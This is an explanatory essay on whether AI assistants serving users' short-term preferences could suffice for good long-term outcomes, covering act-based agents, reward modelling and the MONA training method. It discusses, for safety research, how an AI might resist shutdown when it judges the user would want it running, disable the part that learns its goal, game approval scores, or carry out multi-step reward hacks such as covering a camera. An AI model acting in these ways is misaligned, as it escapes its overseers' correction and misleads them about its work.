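# Whether AI assistants that serve short-term goals are enough for good long-term outcomes

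## The claim that help with immediate goals might be enough

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. A system could learn what someone wants from the next hour's work, or what they want for the world in a thousand years. Building the second kind of system is much harder. In the mid-2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the first kind might be enough. He wrote that people working with capable AI assistants could perhaps form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own, and that if they can, helping them with their short-term goals may be all that a good long-term outcome requires of the AI.

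Christiano made the suggestion in a single, heavily hedged sentence of an essay comparing "ambitious" with "narrow" value learning. It built on an idea he had described in December 2014, that an AI system's overseer (the person who judges its actions) could consult the system while judging it, so that the two would grow more capable together. The essay used this idea to support its larger argument that researchers worried about very powerful AI had been too quick to dismiss narrow value learning as irrelevant to their problem.

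### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Value learning means having a machine use evidence, such as people's behaviour or their answers to questions, to work out what they want, instead of having a programmer write it down. Christiano describes a spectrum of aims for value learning and focuses on the two ends.

The most ambitious kind of AI assistant would learn a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes so well that it no longer needed the person. If its user died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing the user's goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilisation that people would have wanted. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals quite unlike the ones its user would have picked, because it predicts that they would serve the user's real aims better.

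In the narrowest version, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things people want because they help with other things they want) behind what the person is doing now. For example, it learns that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or that she is trying to fix one bug without introducing new ones. It doesn't look for a radically different way to satisfy her deepest values. It may correct her errors, but only those she would recognise as errors herself.

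Rohin Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?*, defines "narrow" a little differently, by behaviour. A method is narrow if it produces the behaviour people want within some domain, with no guarantee outside it. Narrowness therefore comes in degrees. A program that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns their life goals and helps with them over both the short and the long term is very general. If the domain grows to include every possible situation, the result looks a lot like the ambitious project again. Nearly all existing work on learning from preferences counts as narrow by this definition. Shah regards the two definitions as different ways of pointing at the same thing, which seems roughly right, though they differ on systems that copy a person without inferring the person's goals. The claim about assistants depends on Christiano's question of whose long-term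 aims guide what happens, and with a narrow learner those aims stay with the user.

The ambitious project has an obvious theoretical appeal, but Christiano thinks it looks quite hard. It requires settling questions on which people are unsure what they want. People often give inconsistent answers when asked how much their own welfare should count against the welfare of others, or which activities they really want to pursue and which they merely enjoy at the time. He doubts that there is a unified "what I want" in many of these cases, and if there isn't, even a very capable machine couldn't find it. The machine would also have to apply what it learned to unfamiliar subjects, including population ethics (how to weigh the number of people who will ever live against how well they live), which creatures matter, and technologies that nobody has foreseen. Christiano had argued elsewhere that it is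 unclear how to solve this even with unlimited computing power.

One problem, Shah explains, is that people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations they have never met. Another is that behaviour doesn't always show what people value. Someone who watches television until three in the morning may love television, or may just be bad at going to bed. A system meant to serve people better than they serve themselves has to tell these apart, so it needs a model of how people go wrong. If that model is mistaken, the values the system infers will be mistaken too.

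Narrow value learning avoids most of these difficulties. Where a person's preferences are vague or inconsistent, the assistant only has to do as well as a person would and make changes that people would reliably call improvements. But it may not be very useful. Christiano himself raises the objection that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and that in the long run people will want those plans and will want machines to do things in ways no human would have thought of. An assistant that corrects mistakes its user can already recognise doesn't provide this, so narrow value learning could achieve everything it aims for and still leave the important problem unsolved.

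### Three defences of the narrow approach

Christiano replies that nearly everyone, whatever else they value, wants to keep effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to gain resources and influence, and to better understand the world and their own wants. An AI system might learn instrumental goals like these robustly and pursue them as ingeniously as it can. It need not be at much of a disadvantage against rivals, and humans would keep control of whatever it gained. The designers would need a robust version of the concept "meaningful control", which is difficult to achieve. But the system would not have to guess the answers to questions on which people's own intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed.

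A second defence is that even if an AI system can't infer what its user would want for the distant future, it may still understand her well enough to help her think about it. Most errors in deliberation presumably defeat some aim the person has at the time. For example, someone following a long argument wants to keep track of its premises, and an assistant can notice when she forgets one even if it understands none of her larger values. With plenty of time, many advisers and some automated tools, her deliberation might become good enough to define what is valuable, so that an outcome is valuable to the extent that she would judge it so after extensive deliberation.

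The remaining defence, which Christiano calls bootstrapping, is that people with AI assistants may be able to plan far better than people alone, in which case no AI system has to hold the long-term goal.

The three proposals require rather different AI systems. Under the first, a system may well scheme on a grand scale to acquire resources, in ways its user would never have thought of, while the user decides only what the resources are for. This is "narrow" in that the system leaves ultimate values alone, but it goes far beyond help with tasks like scheduling. Under the second, a person's long-term values ultimately guide the AI, through what she would conclude after reflection. The third, bootstrapping, requires the least of each AI system and therefore the most of the people. The plans will be good only if people can recognise a good plan when an assistant presents one.

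Christiano expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, but he added that nobody yet understood the relationship very well. He did not claim to have shown that any of this works.

### Act-based agents

Christiano proposed a family of decision rules for these assistants in *Act based agents*, an article on Arbital, which was a website for explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment. An act-based agent chooses each action based on its user's short-term preferences about that action, whereas a conventional goal-directed agent chooses whatever serves its own objective. The name "act-based" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher and one of the idea's critics.

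Arbital lists three types of agent. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner works out the user's near-term aims and takes the action she would prefer.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a reply to an angry customer. The approval-directed agent predicts how she would rate each possible reply if she considered it at length, and sends the one with the highest expected rating. The imitation learner sends the reply she would have dictated. The narrow value learner works out that she wants to keep the customer without admitting fault, and writes the reply that does that best.

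The three letters would often be nearly the same, but they differ when the task is beyond the system's ability. A commenter on *What is narrow value learning?* gives the example of a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, where the machine can predict the details of X but not of Y. A pure imitator does X half the time and otherwise does something crazy in a failed attempt at Y. A system that infers the aim behind the behaviour learns that X gets a decent result and sticks to X. Imitation also limits performance, since a copy of the user performs about as well as the user. A system that seeks approval isn't limited in quite the same way, because people can often judge work that they couldn't have done.

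Approval direction does limit an agent somewhat, because the agent acts only on ideas that look good both to it and to its overseer. It won't make a brilliant move that she can't appreciate. Christiano answers in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* that the agent can predict what she would say with many assistants, powerful computers, a very long time to think, or the benefit of hindsight, instead of relying on her unaided, hurried judgment. If the agent makes billions of small decisions a second and each one reflects what she would say after careful thought, the agent as a whole can be much smarter than she is.

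Christiano argues that accepting a ceiling makes errors less dangerous. A goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide it, whereas an act-based agent with a slightly wrong picture of its user mostly just does a worse job. If an overseer grew apathetic and rated everything superficially, her approval-directed agent would become lax, but she would notice and could fix it. Even the vaguest understanding of human beings is enough to predict that the user would not approve of being killed, order it or want it. Christiano compares the behaviours that are good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating her, to a massive crater with the right behaviour inside it. A system that starts anywhere in the crater ends up, over time, in the same place.

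Yudkowsky disagreed. As Christiano reports the objection in the comments on Arbital, a machine that predicts humans might generalise from its data to something like "humans approve of actions that maximise expected utility". It would then get the details of "utility" slightly wrong and take some irreversible step that its theory recommends, perhaps even killing the user. Christiano replied that this is an obviously bad prediction about a human, and he thought a competent predictor would notice the error or at least recognise that it was unsure. He conceded that this depends on whether the error is obvious only to humans, who can predict one another more easily because they are human themselves.

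Ryan Carey, another commenter there, raised what looks like the more serious difficulty. Errors near good behaviour are harmless if the agent draws its actions from the range of things people actually do, but they may not be if it optimises. An agent that follows the approval-directed rule literally searches a huge space of actions for the one with the highest predicted approval. That search will tend to find actions whose approval is overestimated, and some of those could be catastrophic.

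Christiano could respond that the agent's internal steps can be approval-directed too, and that no sensible overseer would approve of searching for flaws in her own ratings. But Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects doubts about this response. The worry is that until someone writes down the mathematics that replaces "pick the action with the top score", nobody can be sure the replacement won't amount to the same thing. For now, the crater argument is quite convincing for imitation learners and much less so for approval-directed agents, where its strength depends on how hard the agent searches and whether anybody can supervise the search.

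How to build such agents is a separate question from whether they would be enough. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates the intuition that it should be possible to build AI systems that do only what their supervisors would want, and so, for example, don't lie to them, from Christiano's proposed method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA repeatedly trains a new assistant to match what a person can do with the help of the present ones. A reader can think this method is hopeless and still think such systems are worth pursuing. Christiano first thought that approval-directed agents could not come out of a black-box search, in which designers test candidate systems purely by their behaviour. He later decided that they probably could, and made it his main priority either to handle that case or to find out exactly what stood in the way.

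### What has to be true

One drawback of all act-based agents, according to Christiano, is that they have only as much foresight as the user. For the agents to behave wisely, the user has to be wise and roughly an intellectual peer of the systems she is using. The claim that help with immediate goals is enough is therefore about the people as well as the machines, and it needs something like the following premises.

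1. Assistants can learn what people are trying to do now, well enough that their remaining mistakes are mild and people can catch them. (The goals are "short-term" in that they concern what happens next, though a person's reasons for them may reach much further.)
2. Steps that people judge one at a time can add up to a long plan, including the sort of plan whose early moves look pointless on their own.
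3. Assistants raise their users' judgement along with their own abilities. Users needn't draw level. Christiano thinks it is fine if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in seconds.
4. The team of people and assistants can compete with AI systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, both in the quality of its plans and in the share of influence it holds on to. (For influence, much rests on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people can match whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use.)
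5. The user's judgement stays sound throughout, even though the assistants that inform it also have many chances to bend it.
6. Assistants stay within their tasks, and training on short pieces of work does not leave them with aims that reach beyond those pieces.

The claim fails if any one of its six premises fails badly. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be only about 53%. But the premises aren't independent. Assistants that sharpen their users' judgement also make the long-term plans better and the team more competitive, and users with sharper judgement are more likely to notice when an assistant has started to go wrong.

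The premises don't have to hold forever. Christiano meant direct human involvement to last, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote, by which time people would have better ideas about what to do next. A small failure also often does little harm. For example, a team that plans slightly worse than an autonomous AI falls only a little behind. A failure of premise 5 is more serious, because the user is supposed to notice when anything else goes wrong. If her judgement drifts, she will go on approving steps, her assistants will go on faithfully learning what she approves of, and she may see no sign of trouble.

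## What counts as a short-term preference, and how well an assistant must learn it

A request to book a table for tonight is plainly short-term. "Keep me in control of my company" is harder to classify, since someone can want it this afternoon and for decades afterward. Readers pressed Paul Christiano on this in the comments on his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about whether people with AI systems on their side can win as much influence over the long-run future as AI systems with aims of their own. The answer affects how much an assistant has to learn and how much harm it does if it gets something slightly wrong.

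### Six meanings of "short"

Issa Rice, who found the discussion confusing, listed six ways a preference can be short or long. Suppose a bakery owner asks her assistant what to do about an expiring lease.

| Sense | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | What she wants to happen this month | What she wants for the bakery in 20 years | This is part of what he means by "short" |
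| Acts or goals | The assistant goes by how good she would judge the next step to be | The assistant has a goal, such as a thriving bakery, and does whatever serves it | This is part of what he means by "short" |
| Amount of reflection | What she says now | What she would say after long thought | A separate matter, on which he usually means the long version |
| Depth of search | The assistant compares two rents | The assistant also notices that roadworks will close the street next year | A separate matter: how good the AI is at finding plans |
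| De dicto or de re | The assistant serves "whatever she wants", so its aim changes if somebody talks her round | The assistant serves the particular thing she wanted | A separate matter: short-term preferences allow either |
| Understandable or evaluable | She can follow the reasons for a step without AI help | She can only check the reasons, by a procedure that uses AI assistants | A separate matter, on which he takes neither side |

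(Rice wasn't sure he had understood the de dicto distinction in the essay, and suspected that it might duplicate one of the others.)

Christiano uses "short-term" to describe what the preference is about, namely the next step, not how quickly the person formed it. He usually uses "preference" to mean what someone would want after thinking long and well (her preference-on-reflection), rather than what she says when asked now (her preference-as-elicited). The assistant he has in mind handles the lease this week the way the baker would want it to if she'd had ample time to think.

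A commenter on Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, to explain how a preference can be both short-term and on reflection. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its policy network suggests before any search. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it chooses after searching through an enormous number of continuations. Suppose the network suggests capturing a pawn, but the search finds that the capture wins 45% of the time and a quiet rook move wins 60%. On reflection the program prefers the rook move, which is still only a preference about what to do next. Another commenter took the idea to its limit, where a reasonable program's preference among moves is the true probability of winning after each one.

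At that limit, an act-based player and a goal-directed player make the same moves. This supports one of the doubts Rice collected, that act-based agents might "turn out to be goal-directed agents after all". Christiano accepts most of the premise. He wrote that if an AI system estimated preferences-on-reflection perfectly, the difference between short-term and long-term preferences wouldn't matter much. The difference affects how a system can fall short of that. The case for act-based agents therefore has to rest on what they do when their estimates are wrong.

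Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to including the time horizon on the list. People like the taste of junk food, even on reflection, but avoid it because of its later effects. An assistant that considered only the near future would conclude that its user wants sweets. Demski pointed out that stretching "short" from ten minutes to a hundred years doesn't help, because the assistant would then ignore anything its user thought about the century after that.

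Christiano answered that they had misunderstood each other. He meant preferences about the near future, but people rank near futures by their consequences, including very distant ones. Someone who refuses cake tonight because she hopes to be healthy at seventy has a short-term preference against cake. On this reading, the time horizon is nearly the same as judging by acts, and the objection fails. But the assistant also has to learn more. It can learn that she refuses cake by watching her, but to judge whether she would want a new food, it will need some idea of why she refused.

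Even long reflection may be an imperfect standard. Christiano conceded that reflection might make a person selfish and leave her with values opposed to her present ones, and that perhaps no process of reflection captures what she actually wants. He still thinks reflection is the best mechanism anybody can hope to find, because any better idea could become part of the process.

### The charge of equivocation

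Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has questioned Christiano's proposals at length, had been arguing with him over whether an assistant that defers to its user can compete with an AI system that plans for itself. Dai thought that "short-term" was being used in two senses. Christiano said that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money and keep me in control of it", or better still "acquire flexible influence", which is influence whose use the person can decide later. He didn't mean something like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable".

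Dai replied that the earlier essays read differently. Their examples were booking appointments and fixing bugs, and acquiring flexible influence is a much broader task. It seemed to Dai that Christiano was, probably unintentionally, using a vague term to mean very narrow preferences when he argued for safety and much broader ones when he argued for competitiveness. If so, the argument has a gap. An assistant that books appointments is safe largely because it attempts so little, and that reason doesn't apply to one that gathers power.

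Christiano answered that these are different systems used at different stages. Imitation learners, approval-directed agents and narrow value learners are candidates for a single step of IDA, the training of each new assistant, and are not meant to exceed their overseer. The system that people finally deploy learns from an even smarter AI system, whose estimates of what resources are worth account for everything a hostile rival would know. He also argued that safety requires the broad reading as much as competitiveness does. A user often can't tell whether she is in control of a situation or well informed about it, so to keep her in control, an assistant has to rely on the judgement she would reach on reflection rather than on her impression.

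Christiano first claimed that he had never used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably. Dai then quoted the essay on act-based agents, where Christiano seemed to do so, and where he wrote about the "users" of narrow value learners as though such a learner were the whole AI system. Christiano agreed that he had used "narrow" there in the sense he now gave to "short-term", and apologised for the confusion. Dai lists the matter as resolved.

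In the same thread, Christiano also conceded that an agent trained by narrow value learning alone is probably not aligned and competitive in the way his argument about influence requires. He is relying on many rounds of training in which each generation of assistants makes the next overseer more capable, and isn't claiming that an assistant that is very good at scheduling and debugging would be enough.

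If "preference" means preference-on-reflection throughout, Christiano's usage is mostly consistent, and the accusation that he changes the meaning to suit the argument is mostly wrong. But it is partly right. In his essay on act-based agents, he writes that such agents are robust, in some sense, *because* they have only as much foresight as their users, and that they don't take an action if people can't understand how it helps them. A system that gathers resources whose value its user cannot see has neither protection.

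Dai distinguishes between understandable and evaluable steps. An assistant can't carry out a superhuman strategy if it takes only steps whose reasons its user can follow in her own head. It can if it may also take steps that she can only check by running a procedure in which other assistants do parts of the work, but then she is trusting the procedure. Christiano said he would be surprised if the ambiguity hid an important problem, since he thought the big problems in his proposal lay elsewhere. He may well be right about the ambiguity, but the reliability of the checking is one of those big problems, and Dai's question raises it.

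The difference between the two kinds of preference is most uncomfortable when a user wants to turn the system off. An AI system is corrigible if it helps its overseers to stay informed, to correct it and to remain in control. Dai noted that under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's original definition, a corrigible system cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a correction. A system that serves preferences-on-reflection will resist its user's attempt to turn it off if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that she would on reflection want it to keep running.

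Christiano replied that serving people's short-term preferences-on-reflection produces corrigibility only if they would, on reflection, want it. He expected the system to behave corrigibly, do something its user would on reflection like even better, or make a predictable mistake that a clever enough system might avoid. He also thought that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even when the user wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

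Dai still objected that a system could correctly learn that its user wants an off switch today and then wrongly conclude that she wouldn't want one on reflection. To avoid this, it must also learn how she would reflect, and start from the right person in the right state of mind. Christiano agreed that the system still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail is for it not to be. This seems a strong reason to adopt his suggestion of enforcement. For the off switch at least, the assistant should follow what its user says now, since that is the only preference she can check it against.

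(It may not be her preference alone. According to Dai's list, a system built by Christiano's method would in practice serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps the police or other government bodies. It might well not let its user modify it.)

### Learning goals from comparisons

Developers mostly learn what people want by asking them to compare things. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divide the work into two steps in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The system first learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, by interacting with the user. It then learns to get high scores through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One reason for this approach is that users often understand a task only implicitly. The baker can tell a good letter from a bad one without being able to write down the rules. Reinforcement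 learning from human feedback, the best-known method of this kind, became a standard way to train chatbots.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

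The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

Suppose the baker compares draft letters to a supplier several times and chooses A over B three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score must exceed B's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. She also chooses B over C three times out of four, so B's score is about 1.1 above C's. A's score is then about 2.2 above C's, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that she would choose A over C 90% of the time, even though she has never compared those two. In a modern system, a neural network computes the score from the letter's text, so it can also score letters that nobody has rated.

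That ability makes the method useful, but it relies on the formula's assumption that people usually pick the better option and sometimes slip at random. Consistent errors break this assumption. If the baker always likes letters that sound confident, including ones that get the facts wrong, the scores will count confidence as something she wants. More comparisons of the same kind won't fix this, because they accurately record her preferences-as-elicited. To get nearer to her preferences-on-reflection, somebody has to change the conditions under which she judges, for example by giving her more time, help with checking, or news of how the supplier reacted. Rohin Shah has suggested training the people who give feedback as well. If they think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep options open, the system may learn to do the same.

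A system can also treat its instructions as evidence of what its designer wants. Shah describes a boat race in which the designer has told the system to score as many points as possible. On the training courses, scoring points leads to winning. A method called inverse reward design has the system assume only that the designer chose a reward that works on those courses, so "score points" and "win the race" remain about equally likely readings of the designer's goal. On a new course where scoring points no longer leads to winning, the system can ask which is meant, or do something that is good on both readings. An assistant with an imperfect picture of its user ought to behave in roughly this way. The method works only if the right reading is among those the assistant considers.

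### Whether small errors stay small

Christiano and Yudkowsky continued their dispute over the crater of good-enough behaviour in a long exchange about "genies", AI systems that carry out orders one at a time.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to imagine a genie that is safe as long as a human stays involved, and a second genie that consults her only occasionally. The rest of the time, the second genie predicts what she would have said and acts on that prediction. Christiano claimed that if she behaves sensibly, the second genie fails catastrophically only where the first would have, or where it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, such as predicting that she would give orders that predictably lead to her own death.

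Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that what is obvious to a person may not be obvious to a machine. He described ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and she says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the machine predicts "red" again. The mistake seems absurd to her, but it was a sensible guess given her earlier answers. Some human values and habits of reasoning may be like the contents of the tenth barrel, in that no number of earlier answers reveals them.

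Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. If there is a 1% chance in each round that the user would raise a vital concern, a machine that always acts on its best guess will assume she stays silent every time. Over a hundred rounds, though, there is a 63% chance that she would have spoken up at least once. A machine that drew its guesses at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would avoid this simple version of the problem. Yudkowsky foresaw an answer like this and suggested a harder case, a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds with no final round at which the silence stands out. Consulting the actual person once every thousand rounds would help by giving her about a thousand chances to object, though a decline that slow might escape her too.

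Christiano agreed that such systems will mispredict people, but argued that the resulting failures "don't look malignant". The kind of catastrophe he fears requires a system that intelligently pursues alien goals, and misjudging what someone wants doesn't give a system alien goals, as long as it understands that what she wants is what counts. He also thought that a system could learn to recognise most instructions that a human would vigorously object to. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had yet written down a design in which everything that kills the user is a prediction error, and that such a design would in principle fully solve the problem of building a safe AI.

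He was right that Christiano hadn't produced one. But the barrels show only that a reasonable machine can make mistakes that look ridiculous to people, not that those mistakes will tend towards disaster. For that, something has to search for the disastrous ones, and Ryan Carey's objection describes something that would.

The overestimates that Carey warned of grow as an agent searches harder. Suppose that a thousand possible actions are all equally good, and that the agent's estimate of each is off by a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the action with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 3.2 points, or about 4.9 if there are a million actions. A harder search still finds better actions on average if the actions also differ in real quality by as much as the estimates err. It becomes dangerous when a few errors are much larger than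 any real difference in quality, and we would expect such errors for strange actions, unlike anything the person has ever rated.

Carey mentioned that an agent could avoid the problem by sampling from roughly the range of actions a person might take, instead of choosing the action with the highest predicted approval. For example, it could consider the actions a person might take, keep the top tenth by predicted approval, and pick one of those at random. It would then be at most ten times as likely as the person to do any particular terrible thing. If a person would do it one time in a billion, the agent would do it at most one time in a hundred million. The drawback is that the agent isn't much better than a person on a good day.

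Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky doesn't answer Carey, and he nearly said so. He wrote that his system for spotting objectionable instructions would work on predicted human behaviour, but that something might go wrong if plans were "optimized for not being classified as objectionable". He thought this should never happen. The second step of reward modelling comes close to it, since reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that gets a high learned score, even when the score is mistaken. Developers can collect fresh comparisons as the behaviour changes, and can penalise behaviour that strays far from where it began. Both measures help keep the system's behaviour within the range where the scores are reliable.

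Yudkowsky would rather not rely on learning alone. He suggested that a genie should avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expects, so a person can check them. He said this is far from easy to specify, but gave better than even odds that a system good enough to need no checking would be much harder to build. Christiano would have the assistant learn caution from its user. If she asks it to paint all the cars pink, it takes the request as evidence about which steps she would approve of, and she wouldn't approve of a plan with enormous side effects. They disagree largely about whether a machine can learn such things reliably from examples.

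This question is still open, and the hard part is that people will use assistants in situations unlike the ones the assistants were trained on. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms thinks that a sufficiently paranoid training regime has some chance of producing a "semi-safe" corrigible AI of general ability, even with current techniques, but that trying to build one has a significant chance of killing everyone. He predicts that whichever company builds one first will not have focused heavily on making it robust to unfamiliar situations.

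### When the user's goals go out of date

An assistant can learn its user's goals correctly and still go wrong later because the world has changed. Wei Dai raised this problem with Rohin Shah, using money as an example. Dai values US dollars because he can buy things with them, and would stop valuing them if he couldn't. He asked how an assistant that had learned only that he values dollars would find out that it should stop collecting them.

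Shah said that by default it wouldn't. Somebody has to actively work to keep such a system on course, and he knew of no research on how to do so. Dai asked whether, if the dollar were about to collapse, the user herself would need to foresee that her assistant might sell everything else she owns for dollars, and rush to give it new training data. Shah hoped not, and thought it quite possible that the system could work out for itself when it needs to ask. He was also picturing slow shifts in priorities rather than overnight reversals. An assistant has to catch slow shifts eventually to stop errors from compounding, but until then it could carry on as before and, where it was unsure, keep its user's options open.

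Dai doubted that it could do even that, because which options are worth keeping depends on what they are for. He said that keeping options open is a simple idea to someone who knows the final aims, just as a huge multiplication table is simple to someone who knows what multiplication is. Without the aims, it is a mass of separate facts that are hard to learn and harder to extend to new cases. He saw the same difficulty with resources. An assistant could easily learn a list of the things its user has found useful so far and how much each is worth, but that list would generalise badly. Shah wanted the assistant to learn "resources" as a general concept, so that it could recognise new ones in an unfamiliar world. Dai didn't see how a system could do this without at least a rough idea of what the resources were ultimately for.

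Shah first answered that keeping someone's options open is a robustly good way to help them when you don't know what they want. Dai objected that a narrow value learner has no notion of "helping someone" to fall back on, only an algorithm that infers goals. Shah also admitted that with a short enough time horizon, it might be better to bet on the most likely goal. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that its user wants one thing and 30% sure that she wants another, and that acting on the wrong guess gains nothing. If success is worth 1, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7. Waiting for her answer is worth 1 minus whatever the delay loses, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.3. But if she is asleep and the assistant counts only what happens before she wakes up, waiting is worth nothing to it, so it will act on the more likely guess.

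By the end, Shah and Dai had moved closer together. Shah expected the assistant to learn something about people's final aims, such as that they don't want to die, that they probably want happiness rather than suffering, and that they want conscious life to continue. It would use this knowledge to interpret their immediate goals, but couldn't turn it into a formula to maximise. Dai compared this to a human assistant who has a fair idea of what her boss wants from life and uses it to do her job, but doesn't set out to run his life for him. Shah mostly accepted the comparison, but stressed that he was speculating. This weakens the claimed advantage of narrow value learning, which was that the machine wouldn't have to deal with people's deepest values. A good assistant apparently needs to know a fair amount about those values, though much less precisely than a machine that acts on them alone.

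Shah drew a firmer conclusion about AI systems that act on their own for a very long time (he had centuries in mind). If such a system has learned only people's immediate goals, it must have some source of feedback to keep it on track, because those goals will change. He compared this to driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An engineer could in principle calculate every turn of the wheel in advance from the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car, but nobody will ever manage that. A car with sensors only has to detect when it drifts and steer back. Ambitious value learning resembles the calculation in advance. The feedback needn't come from a separate device, since the system might ask people questions simply because asking is a good way to help.

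A simple design for learning from feedback keeps a running estimate of what the user wants and always acts to satisfy the current estimate. Shah pointed out that switching off the part that learns from the user would look like an excellent plan by that estimate, because nobody could then change the goal. One of his readers suggested teaching the system that people's disapproval of such tampering outweighs anything it could gain by it, or rewarding it more when it is surer of what they want, so that it has a reason to keep learning. Shah found the first idea promising and thought that uncertainty about the goal could also help. He acknowledged that his comparison with the car is imperfect, because the driver knows she is going to Los Angeles, while people giving feedback to an AI system are still finding out what they want.

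## How approved short steps can add up to a long plan

Someone has to think about where a long plan is going, but it doesn't have to be the assistant. Suppose the bakery owner wants to open a second shop in three years. Her assistant suggests that she start recording what sells in each hour of the day. The records won't help her open the shop this week, but she knows a bank will want to see such figures before lending her money, so she rates the suggestion highly. Training rewards the assistant only for that rating, not for anything that happens afterwards. The next day it suggests another step, and she rates that one too. If her ratings reflect how much each step helps her reach her distant goal, the steps can add up to a three-year plan, even though the assistant was never rewarded for looking beyond its next rating.

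The foresight here comes from her, as it does with all of Christiano's act-based agents. So the plan can be much better than one she would have made alone only if she can recognise good steps she wouldn't have thought of.

### Recognising a good step and finding one

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people need to train AI systems to pursue long-term goals at all. In his toy example, a user wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. She asks an AI system for a plan, and then for new steps as circumstances change. The system can find a plan that would work, but its only goal is for her to reward its current suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take over the reward process.

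Carlsmith thinks she may well succeed. If she can tell good steps from bad ones, the system's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that really lead to the billion. Someone might object that steering the world towards such an unlikely outcome takes superhuman thinking aimed at a distant goal, which is what people fear from AI. Carlsmith grants that the system is directing some kind of long-range planning at the world. But it plans only in the ways that earn a reward now, so it lacks the usual reason to gather power for later. He suggests thinking of it as a succession of agents, each caring about a very short stretch of time.

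The example works only if good steps are easier to recognise than to find, which they often are. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Lindner said he often hears a student's research proposal and thinks someone should definitely do it, though he would never have come up with it himself.

The advantage is clearest with finished work, though, such as a completed sudoku, which anyone can check in a minute or two. Carlsmith's user has to judge whether steps are legal, ethical and profitable before she knows how they will turn out. He stipulates that she can, but an actual user might mistake tax fraud for a clever arrangement and approve it.

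Much useful work requires less of her than this. Carlsmith, who was mainly interested in AI safety research, thinks AI systems could do a lot of it in short pieces that people can supervise, such as running brief experiments, looking for bugs in a codebase or drafting papers. People would think about the long-term effects themselves.

Carlsmith lists four reservations about getting long-range plans out of a short-sighted system. First, some of the tasks that safety requires may be so hard that people can't check the steps (Yudkowsky's favourite example is building steerable nanotechnology). Second, developers may lack enough control over an AI system's goals to make it care only about the short term. Third, someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into a dangerous long-term planner, a worry Carlsmith thinks is correct. Fourth, the method may not compete with training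 systems on long-term goals. He calls all four fair, but still thinks the method seems "quite a bit safer" than building a system with a long-term goal.

### MONA beside ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Lindner, turned the idea into a training method and tested it in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where at least two of the steps are useless alone but together earn a high reward. For example, an agent might cover a camera and then do something the camera was there to stop.

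Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent that is in situation s₁ to choose the action a₁ with the highest value of

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …].

Here r is the reward for each action, E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

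I(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁).

I is the action's immediate reward. A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. There is no longer a sum over future rewards, so the agent's training takes the future into account only through A. The overseer has to give her approval without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose that covering the camera now allows a big reward ten steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives covering the camera some of the credit for that reward, so the agent learns to do it again. Under MONA, covering the camera gets no credit for the later reward, so the agent learns to do it only if the overseer approves of that step. She will probably find it odd, even if she doesn't know what it is for.

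Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with causal diagrams. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the present step, so the method does nothing to prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as flattery.

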